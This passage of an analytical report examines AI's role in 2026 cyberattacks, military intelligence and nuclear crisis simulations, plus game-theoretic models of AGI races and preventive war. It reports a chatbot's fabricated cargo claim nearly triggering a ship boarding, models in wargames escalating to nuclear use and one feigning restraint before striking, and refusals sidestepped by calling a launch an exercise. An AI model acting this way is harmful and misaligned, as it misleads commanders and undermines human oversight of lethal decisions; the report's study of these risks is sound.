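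Victims also have limited means of knowing whether AI was used, because a well-written fraudulent email might come from a language model or from a criminal who writes well. In a separate survey by the security firm Proofpoint, 65 per cent of ransomware victims thought AI had made the attack more effective, mostly through better phishing, impersonation and password theft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026). Proofpoint's strategy chief, Ryan Kalember, told Greenberg in *AI Enhanced Two Thirds of Ransomware Attacks* that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but has improved the attacks that lead to it.

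A third survey, Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), gives some support to this view. It found that software flaws caused only 18 per cent of ransomware attacks, down 14 points, while phishing and other malicious email caused half. Sophos collected the answers between January and March, before the autumn wave, so the proportions may have changed. But if most ransomware still starts with a deceived employee, much of AI's help to criminals comes in a form that fixing software flaws cannot stop.

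Even so, the share of victims who pay has fallen, from 78 per cent in Semperis' 2024 survey to 69 per cent in 2025 and 59 per cent in 2026. Better preparation might explain the decline, which is at least hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has left defenders helpless.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

As far as anyone can see, defenders have used AI on a larger scale than attackers have. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months,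 warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, notes that the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, fixed over a thousand flaws in its core in a single month.

VulnCheck found that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, and that this share has stayed roughly steady. Because the number of recorded flaws has doubled, this implies about 1,400 exploited flaws so far in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. The count doesn't measure how many victims each flaw produced, and one exploited flaw in a popular program can do more harm than a hundred in obscure ones.

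Finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that a critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed, about 4 per cent of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Maintainers may have fixed others that the ledger doesn't mark as fixed, and many maintainers are volunteers who suddenly have hundreds of reports to read. A criminal with a similar model could independently find any flaw that remains unfixed.

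Even repaired flaws create work for defenders, who must install the updates. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", when all their systems need updates at once, according to The Record. Updates also don't remove intruders who are already inside. Pogorelec notes that businesses under pressure to reopen often restore their systems before they know whether the attackers have gone, and some victims in the Semperis survey paid because they could not remove the attackers.

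### The PHP emergency

The best single test so far of the race between attackers and defenders began on 21 October 2026, when the developers of PHP released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. An estimated 70 per cent of websites use this programming language. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The Swiss agency warned the same day that attackers could run malicious code on affected servers without logging in, and advised owners to also check devices with PHP built in.

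Word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before defenders could repair them. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attacks had succeeded against servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

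Defenders found the flaws first, and the predicted disaster did not happen in the days when most machines were exposed. But they were also lucky. If a criminal group or an intelligence service had run the same audit, it could have kept the result secret, and attackers would have been inside systems before defenders began to patch them. The defence also did some harm, because websites cut off their own users. Such emergencies may become routine. Four weeks later the Swiss agency issued a similar warning about a critical flaw in Java, another very widely used language.

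British officials are more worried about the near future than about the attacks seen so far. Horne warned at the start of November of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents, although experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws. Three weeks later, in the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), his agency reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true, because some of those attackers might have switched to AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway. On 1 December the agency went further in a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

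The usual official view, given in NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, is that attackers gain first and defenders may gain later. This order makes sense because decades of old software are already in use, whereas companies can check new software with AI before selling it. Those checks leave attackers less to find and avoid a race to install repairs. According to Futurescot, the NCSC also hopes that "blue" agents will eventually spot and contain intruders in real time while "red" agents search the same network for weaknesses. That would help against attacks like those seen in India, which took only a few hours, too fast for human reviewers, but it is still a plan.

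### Profit and sabotage

NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want. Evidence about criminals therefore does not transfer directly to states, whose aims differ. A ransomware group does not care which school pays, so cheap agents that test old weaknesses suit it well. It also needs the victim to feel the damage at once and give in, and criminals still rely heavily on frightening people to achieve this. Attackers had threatened employees' families or friends at 37 per cent of the organisations Semperis surveyed.

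A state that wants to cut off an enemy's electricity needs to break into particular systems, which may be well defended. It may have to stay hidden there for months, until its leaders decide to act, and then cause physical effects that engineers cannot quickly reverse. The attackers who broke into two Swiss infrastructure operators caused no major disruption, and because nobody knows who they were, it is unclear whether they wanted to. They might have been thieves who found little worth stealing, or agents of a state preparing for a later attack.

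The espionage campaign of 2025 shows that at least one state-sponsored group already trusts AI with most of an operation. But spying can tolerate more failures than sabotage. A spy who gets into only a handful of 30 targets still obtains new secrets, whereas an attempt to cause a blackout would leave most of the power on at that success rate.

Infrastructure may be easier to attack than this suggests, because some of it is badly protected. In November the Swiss agency reported successful attacks on cooling and refrigeration controls whose owners had not taken the recommended precautions, though it did not attribute them to AI. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) says that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Criminals could also accidentally cause the kind of damage a state might intend, if an AI agent sent to extort money from a water company disabled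 something its owner did not understand.

### What the record implies for a disabling first strike

No recorded cyberattack comes close to the "splendid first cyber strike" that Mitre described to the US Senate. Recorded attacks have succeeded mostly against neglected systems, one organisation at a time, while a country's means of cyber retaliation are probably among its best-guarded networks.

Mass repair also makes such a strike harder to prepare. An attacker has to collect secret ways into the rival's systems and hope that they stay open until the day. Suppose that the plan needs one hidden flaw in each of 20 systems, and that each flaw has a 10 per cent chance of being found and repaired in any month, independently of the others. These numbers are again invented. The chance that all 20 are still open after one month is:

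0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

After three months it is about 0.2 per cent. This is what Danzig meant when he called the first mover's advantage perishable. At the pace of repairs in October 2026, that advantage might disappear quickly.

However, an attacker with an AGI could find spare flaws with little effort. With two independent ways into each system, the chance that every system is still open after a month rises to 82 per cent. The strike's success therefore depends on whether flaws remain plentiful, and for now they seem to be, judging by Anthropic's ledger. The PHP flaws are even more worrying, because two faults in one common language exposed an enormous number of servers at once. Armed forces also use a lot of commercial software, and may take longer than website operators to update it.

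A bigger gap in the evidence is that it comes mostly from attackers who lacked the best AI models. The criminals of 2026 typically used open-weight models or resold access, while AI companies restricted who could use their most capable hacking models, which defenders sometimes had. A government with a leading model might do far better than these criminals, and would have strong reasons to keep its successes secret. The attacks so far are good evidence that AI has made cybercrime faster and cheaper, but they do little to rule out a disabling strike.

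### Measurements that would settle the balance

Existing counts of attacks and victims are too inconsistent to show whether attackers or defenders gain more. FortiGuard Labs reported a 389 per cent rise in ransomware victims, while Malwarebytes reported an 8 per cent rise in attacks in 2025. The two firms may have counted different things over different periods, and both counts omit victims who never report an attack.

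The most useful figure would be the gap between how long attackers take to exploit a published flaw and how long owners take to repair, say, 90 per cent of the affected machines. If repair times fell faster than exploitation times, defenders would be gaining, however many flaws researchers announced. It would also help to know whether attackers or defenders first found each exploited flaw. A rise in the share of attacks that use flaws unknown to defenders would be a much worse sign than the present run of break-ins through old flaws.

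Governments could collect better data on harm with few changes to existing reporting systems. Switzerland already requires operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks. It could also ask about failed attempts, hours of lost service and the evidence that AI was involved, using one definition that distinguishes an attacker's AI from the victim's own. Total losses and downtime matter more than the number of AI-assisted attacks, which will rise even if AI only replaces older tools.

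None of this would measure how well a first strike would work. To test that, a government would have to build copies of its own military networks, give the same leading model to an attacking team and a defending team, and count how many systems the attackers could keep access to at once, and for how many weeks. It would probably keep the result secret, since a bad one could help rivals find weaknesses.

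## Can armed forces rely on general AI models?

AI agents that usually fail can still be useful to criminals, but armed forces now use similar models for work in which one mistake can kill civilians or provoke another nuclear power. How far armed forces can rely on a model depends on the task and on who checks the result.

### Advice and authority

Armed forces use general models to summarise intelligence, suggest and rank targets, help staff officers draft plans, and look for ways into enemy networks. In most of these jobs the model only advises, and a person decides what to do. A model has authority to act when it can carry out the decision itself, as the agents in the AISI tests could when they broke into real systems. Cyber operations come closest to giving a model this authority, because an agent takes many small steps without asking anyone.

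An officer's formal authority to approve a strike offers less protection than it seems to if everything the officer knows about the target comes from a model. The model's errors then carry over into the officer's decision.

### The US strategy and the war with Iran

In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI Acceleration Strategy to create an "AI-first" military. AI is to support decisions from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and to help turn intelligence into military capabilities faster (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). The strategy also aims to give leading AI models to all three million military and civilian personnel, at every classification level, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

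Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to the military's use of AI. The Pentagon's principles still require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable. But CNN found that different organisations used different systems and safety procedures, and that they had no single standard for verifying what the AI produced. Some bureaucratic barriers are safeguards, so it matters a lot which ones Hegseth removes.

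The US military used AI more in the war with Iran, where Claude helped to choose targets, than in any earlier conflict, according to Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* reports that the military kept using Claude despite a government-wide ban that followed a dispute with Anthropic, and did not explain exactly how it used the model. An internal Pentagon memo hinted at further uses in nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*. Work on nuclear weapons also includes maintenance and planning, so the memo does not show that Claude had any part in launch decisions.

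The pace of the war left little time for checking targets. Air Force Times reported that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day, or about one every 86 seconds. Twenty people reviewing targets around the clock could have spent just under half an hour on each, though planners had presumably studied many of them before the war.

In the same campaign, a US missile strike on an Iranian elementary school killed more than 150 people. Many critics blamed AI, but former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Preliminary findings pointed to old intelligence that did not show the school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, said there was no excuse for failing to verify that intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military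 used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

If this account is right, AI did not cause the error. But a model that ranks targets from an outdated database cannot correct the database, and it gives a small staff more targets to check in the same time.

### The report about a Chinese ship

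In the best-known case of a general model misleading an armed force, US forces prepared in spring 2026 to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an analyst wrongly reported that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The case became public on 18 September 2026 and was described for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

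The analyst, who worked for US Special Operations Command, asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The analyst could have caught the error by comparing the answer with the underlying intelligence, but did not notice anything wrong.

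With more help from AI, the analyst then wrote up the answer in the usual format for intelligence reports and sent it out. A second analyst might have caught the error at this stage, and a clear label would at least have warned readers that the central claim came from a chatbot. But the report looked like any other, and officers were used to trusting reports in that format.

Commanders treated the report as accurate and did not ask for a second, independent source before committing forces. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used an AI chatbot and that it had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

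Only this last check worked. If the rules require such a check before every boarding, the system worked, though very late, but if the check happened only because one official had doubts, the two countries were lucky.

CNN's account, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), rests on four unnamed sources. Two described the preparations to board, and one of those two and another source described the aircraft. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Other reports, including *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) in China's state-run *Global Times*, repeat CNN's account without independently confirming it. Some details have changed in the retelling. For example,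 the *Jerusalem Post* says the analyst discovered the error, whereas CNN credits officials who reviewed the report.

One source said that the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have responded. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors found none, and China protested angrily but did not fight. However, China had agreed to that inspection, which took place in a Saudi port. An armed boarding during a war would have been much more dangerous. The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence services can make this kind of mistake without a chatbot.

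According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the US armed forces have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they choose targets.

### Why better models still need checking

More capable models will probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. In an invented example, one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear parts, and a model classifies 99 per cent of ships correctly, whether or not they carry any. Among 10,000 ships, the model would flag about 100 without nuclear parts and one with them, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the share would be only about 9 per cent. An alarm is more likely to be real for a ship that is already under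 suspicion, as this one seems to have been, but it would still need confirmation from a second source.

People may also check a good model less. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at Wharton, the American business school, found that people who used language models spent less and less time examining the results, and relied on a model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that chatbots' flattering tone gives users false confidence. According to MINT Lab, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that in war, operators with too much data will end up clicking "accept, accept, accept", leaving human oversight in name only.

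Training officers to distrust AI would help only if they knew when they were relying on it. The commanders in the ship case apparently thought they were reading a report by a human analyst.

### Models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also put models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they handle a crisis. The best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, tested five models, now long out of date, in wargames. All five were prone to sudden escalation, even to nuclear weapons, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Rivera and colleagues found no pattern that predicted when a model would escalate.

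Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate test with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, to represent an accident or a disobedient commander, and only the side whose action was replaced knew about it.

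The models used nuclear weapons readily:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are consistent with each model appearing 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7 per cent represents a single appearance. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice.

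In 95 per cent of the study's games, both sides made nuclear signals, a category that includes alerts and posturing. The rates of actual nuclear use are lower but still worrying. Press coverage has often reduced the study to the 95 per cent figure. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), for example, blurs the difference between signalling and use when it describes models that "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time".

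GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on deadlines. When a game had no fixed end, it used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of its appearances and lost every game against the other models. When it faced a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of those games. In one game it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint and then launched a large nuclear attack, which an accident turned into all-out war. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe under one kind of time pressure can be dangerous under another, though he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios in which they appeared.

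Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. Threats did not work well, since opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. Never making concessions would be a serious fault in an adviser. The Cuban Missile Crisis ended partly because President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, an option that these models might never have recommended.

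### What the games leave out

The design of Payne's study probably encouraged escalation. The models were playing to win, and no one would die if they were reckless. The instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning that backing down could cost a country its allies. A model that plays such a leader aggressively may be following its instructions. The sample is also small, and newer models have replaced all three that were tested.

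Results like these are also fragile. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several of nine models refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch, but all nine answered when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. So a model's choices in a game may not show what it would advise in a real crisis. The refusals are also a weak safeguard if a staff officer can avoid them by calling the crisis an exercise.

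For an army, how much a model's advice changes with the wording of a question may matter more than how aggressive the advice is on average, because a commander can allow for an adviser who is always hawkish much more easily than for an inconsistent one. The advice may also depend on which country is involved. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites an evaluation based on UN Security Council records in which models generally favoured Western nations and disfavoured Russia.

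Payne had no human players for comparison, so his study cannot show that models are more warlike than people. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive and could not properly represent differences between opponents. MINT Lab gives a milder account, in which the models resembled the experts overall but differed on key actions, and the results changed with the framing and with whether the researchers simulated dialogue between players. These accounts can both be right if the models made similar choices to the experts on most questions but were more aggressive on the few that could start a war.

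That wargame did not include nuclear options. The most useful comparison would be to have human experts and current models play Payne's game with identical instructions. If the experts also used tactical nuclear weapons in most games, the models' use of them would be largely due to the game itself.

### Could AI make misjudgement less likely?

People are also unreliable in a crisis, and a machine could avoid some of their mistakes. Models can read more material than any staff, read it faster, and produce ideas "without human bias or emotion", according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. They don't get tired either. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computer records showed it climbing. An assistant that flagged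 the discrepancy might have saved everyone on board.

The claim about bias is too generous, since models learn from human writing. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 repeatedly predicted that its opponents would show more restraint than they did, an error that resembles the wishful thinking of human leaders in the past. Gemini once wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real strike, but still predicted only a threat and lost to a nuclear attack. The models generally predicted their opponents' moves well until a deadline changed how those opponents behaved. They might therefore be useful for routine monitoring but much less useful in the unusual moments when leaders most need good advice.

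AI may be safest when used to challenge a conclusion instead of supplying one. In the ship case, a second model with access to the original intelligence could have looked for evidence against the claim about the cargo. It would add little protection if it shared the first model's weaknesses, so a person would still need to check the source.

### Nuclear launch decisions

An essay in AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. Such a system would have to resist enemies who fed it false data, and there has never been a nuclear war between two armed sides for it to learn from. Armies want AI for finding and striking moving targets quickly, but most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. The essay also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Its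 main argument is that political leaders trust their own judgement, and that neither an elected president nor an authoritarian ruler would give up the most important decision of their life. The United States and China have also said that AI should never make that decision.

This is convincing about formal authority. The essay also says that leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement, but AI can mislead them even if that is true. In the ship case, commanders used their own judgement on false information from a chatbot. A warning that AI had helped to prepare could mislead a president in the same way, even one who decided personally whether to launch.

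The essay itself describes miscalculation as a realistic route to war, and adds that AI-guided hypersonic weapons could cut the time for a nuclear decision from roughly 15–30 minutes to less than ten. The officials who stopped the boarding had time to look at the report again, but leaders who believed that missiles were on the way might not.

### Power or mistakes

Between nuclear powers, early AGI's mistakes look more dangerous than its power. A decisive strike would need an enormous technical lead and a long series of successes, whereas a chatbot with no authority helped bring American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship. For a country without nuclear weapons, such as Iran, AGI's power is probably the greater danger, because an enemy that can find and hit 1,000 targets in a day is a great threat even if its targeting is accurate.

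Greater ability could also make the mistakes worse. An early AGI that had just broken an enemy's code might still misread a cargo list, and officers impressed by the code-breaking would feel less need to check the list.

Researchers could test this in a controlled exercise by randomly assigning teams of officers to work with or without a leading model. Each team would receive a stream of realistic cases, including a few real threats and a few convincing false ones. Researchers would count how often each team committed forces against a false threat and how often it missed a real one. About 100 teams in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise in false commitments from 10 to 25 per cent.

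Repeating the exercise with each new generation of models would show which danger was growing. If false commitments became rarer as models improved, power would become the greater worry. If they remained just as common because officers checked less, armed forces would need to adopt more capable models more slowly.

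## Would fear of a rival's AGI lead to an attack?

A mistaken report about a rival's AGI could do far more damage than one about a ship's cargo, because a government that expects to lose everything later may decide to attack now.

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and a pre-emptive attack when an enemy attack seems about to happen. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq had no nuclear weapon to use. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop an AGI, but the strikes showed that AI facilities can be hit. At least one analyst has urged the US government to consider striking the data centres behind a Chinese AGI before China finishes it.

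### The beliefs that raise the risk

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, offer a framework for judging this danger. The newsletter Import AI quotes their four variables:

- the expected shift in the balance of power
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable

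A rough calculation, which is not theirs, shows how the variables interact. A government that cared only about its expected losses would attack if:

chance that the rival uses AGI against it × loss if that happens × chance that an attack prevents it > cost of attacking

As an invented example, suppose the loss would be 80, an attack would have a 60 per cent chance of preventing it, and the attack itself would cause a loss of 30.

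- Leader who is 90 per cent sure of the threat: 0.9 × 80 × 0.6 ≈ 43, so attack
- Leader who is 50 per cent sure: 0.5 × 80 × 0.6 = 24, so hold back

The first leader would also not attack if the attack had only a 30 per cent chance of working. If the risk of nuclear retaliation raised the loss from attacking to 60, even complete certainty about the threat would not justify an attack.

Burdette and Demelash find that the danger of an attack is greatest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever builds it first. Rapid change leaves no time to catch up or negotiate, and a lasting lead makes a setback permanent. Leaders who expect AGI to spread slowly, as electricity did, have little reason to attack.

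They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the second finding to preventive attacks in general. A state with AGI would have a better idea of what the technology could do, and might use it to make an attack easier and more effective. The state without it has more to fear, but would be attacking a stronger rival on the basis of a guess.

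Other writers think the danger is greater. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places the estimate by Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of those it cites and Burdette's at the low end.

Import AI points out that officials need to understand how powerful AGI might be, but that under the framework, convincing them could make an attack more likely. Staying silent would do little to solve this, since AI companies already tell the public that AGI will transform the world.

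### Long uncertainty or too much speed?

The RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues contains two opposite accounts of why the race is dangerous. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, blames the long uncertain period before AGI arrives. She starts from Robert Jervis's security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself and its rival, unable to tell whether the weapons are defensive, assumes the worst. AI makes the dilemma worse because much of the progress is in private code and data, which outsiders cannot count the way they count missiles. Kreps compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

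She therefore thinks a faster race could be safer, provided governments can follow one another's progress through published test results, computing use and similar signs. She also hopes AGI itself would help by forecasting how a rival might interpret a blockade or where sanctions could lead. Governments and companies could build their own forecasting systems but agree on common ways to test them.

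A state with a lead in AGI has good reason to hide it. Kreps accepts that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not. Her history is also only partly reassuring, since the Korean War, the building of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban Missile Crisis all came after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Both sides could have the bomb and still misread each other. In Payne's nuclear games, deadlines upset the models' predictions, so AI forecasts might not help much in such a crisis.

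Uncertainty about how close a rival is to AGI may provoke an attack, but uncertainty about whether AGI would be decisive may prevent one. In the calculation above, a leader attacks if convinced that AGI would be decisive and holds back if doubtful. Patell and Guest cite work by the political scientist Robert Powell on how bargaining can fail and lead to conflict even when both sides know everything about each other. A state about to become much stronger cannot easily prove that it will keep its promises afterwards.

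Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that fear of falling behind makes companies and countries rush and cut corners. Companies sometimes used to hold a finished model for many months before releasing it, but by 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks to examine one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage expects the consequences of cutting corners to become more serious as armed forces adopt the technology, and warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

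Brundage has better evidence than Kreps, because shorter testing times have been documented, while nobody has yet seen AGI calm a crisis. His forecast has also held up better. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. But Kreps is right that secrecy is dangerous. A race that was both fast and secret would be worst, because governments would have more to fear and less time to check whether their fear was justified.

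Karl Mueller, another contributor, thinks stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. If so, Fearon's arguments against a disarming strike would help prevent an attack only if governments accepted them. No state attacked another when OpenAI's president announced the AGI era in September 2026, but this is only weak evidence of safety, because a product launch is very different from an intelligence report that a rival can destroy your missiles.

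### A race in which disaster does not deter

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) argues that the prospect of a shared catastrophe might not make everyone more careful. The revised version, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), compares the AGI race with a nuclear first strike.

For the nuclear case, let V be the prize for a successful strike, p the chance of success, I the cost of striking and D the cost of the disaster that follows failure. Waiting preserves the existing situation, which counts as zero. A strike is therefore worthwhile only if:

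pV − (1 − p)D − I > 0

V > (I + (1 − p)D) / p

With I = 2, D = 100 and p = 0.5, the prize must exceed:

(2 + 0.5 × 100) / 0.5 = 104

If D doubles to 200, the prize must exceed 204. As in ordinary deterrence, the worse a nuclear war would be, the more a leader must hope to gain before starting one.

In the AGI race, p becomes the chance that the AGI is safe. An unsafe one ruins both sides, whoever deployed it. If the winner takes the whole prize, the two choices are worth:

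- Deploy first: pV − (1 − p)D − I
- Let the rival deploy first: −(1 − p)D

The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels out when a government compares them. Deploying first is better whenever pV is greater than I. With the same numbers, the prize only has to exceed 4, however large D is.

Deploying still produces an expected loss unless the prize exceeds 104. Tan calls the range between 4 and 104 the suicide region. If the prize is 50, deploying first is worth −27 and letting the rival deploy first is worth −50, so each side hurries towards a loss to avoid a bigger one. Doubling D raises the region's upper limit to 204 without slowing the race.

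A government's confidence in its own safety work makes this worse. Suppose it thinks its own AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent. With D at 100, the threshold falls to −16, so the government would deploy an AGI with no other value just to stop the rival from deploying first. Tan finds similar reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

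These results depend on the assumption that waiting does nothing to reduce the risk, because the rival will certainly deploy an equally dangerous system. A small change to this assumption brings D back. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival will also hold back, waiting avoids a tenth of the danger, and the threshold becomes:

(2 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 100) / 0.5 = 14

Doubling D now raises the threshold to 24. If the rival were certain to hold back, the threshold would be 104, the same as in the nuclear case.

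Waiting could also allow more safety research. Tan assumes that the chance of a safe AGI rises with research time, but he compares the two choices at the same moment. If waiting led the rival to deploy later, with a 70 per cent chance of safety instead of 50 per cent, the threshold would be 44 per cent. His model is therefore a good warning about what happens once neither side still expects the other to hold back, but it doesn't show that shared danger can never restrain them.

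RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* is more hopeful. By Tan's account, it finds that safe development can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. He replies that it describes a choice made before the race starts, while his own model describes a race already under way. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that shared risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. For competing companies, however, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a result closer to Tan's. They find that once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

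Tan suggests requiring whichever side deploys AGI first to post a large deposit, which it would forfeit if its AGI had no independent safety certificate. He admits that nobody could post enough to cover global ruin. He also suggests sharing the prize with the loser, who would need about 49 per cent of it, using the numbers above, for the race to be as cautious as both sides together would want. Monitoring would help while both sides were far from AGI. But near the end it could show the slower side that it was about to lose and set off a sprint, which is a serious problem for Kreps's faith in transparency.

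Tan's model doesn't include the option to attack, which is a large omission for the question of war. In the example with a prize of 50, an attack that reliably stopped the rival would be better than either racing or waiting if the attacker lost less than 27 by it. If D doubled, the attack would be better at any loss below 77. The prospect of a shared catastrophe could therefore be a reason for war even if it doesn't slow the race.

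### RAND's rehearsals

RAND has used role-playing exercises to try to learn how people would behave in such crises. In its Day After AGI exercises, a group discusses an imaginary emergency for two hours and recommends what the US president should do. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 sessions, nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours in about a year.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which participants first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company said it had already done so and asked the government for direct support. Many participants favoured more investment, looser energy regulation or giving AI companies access to classified data.

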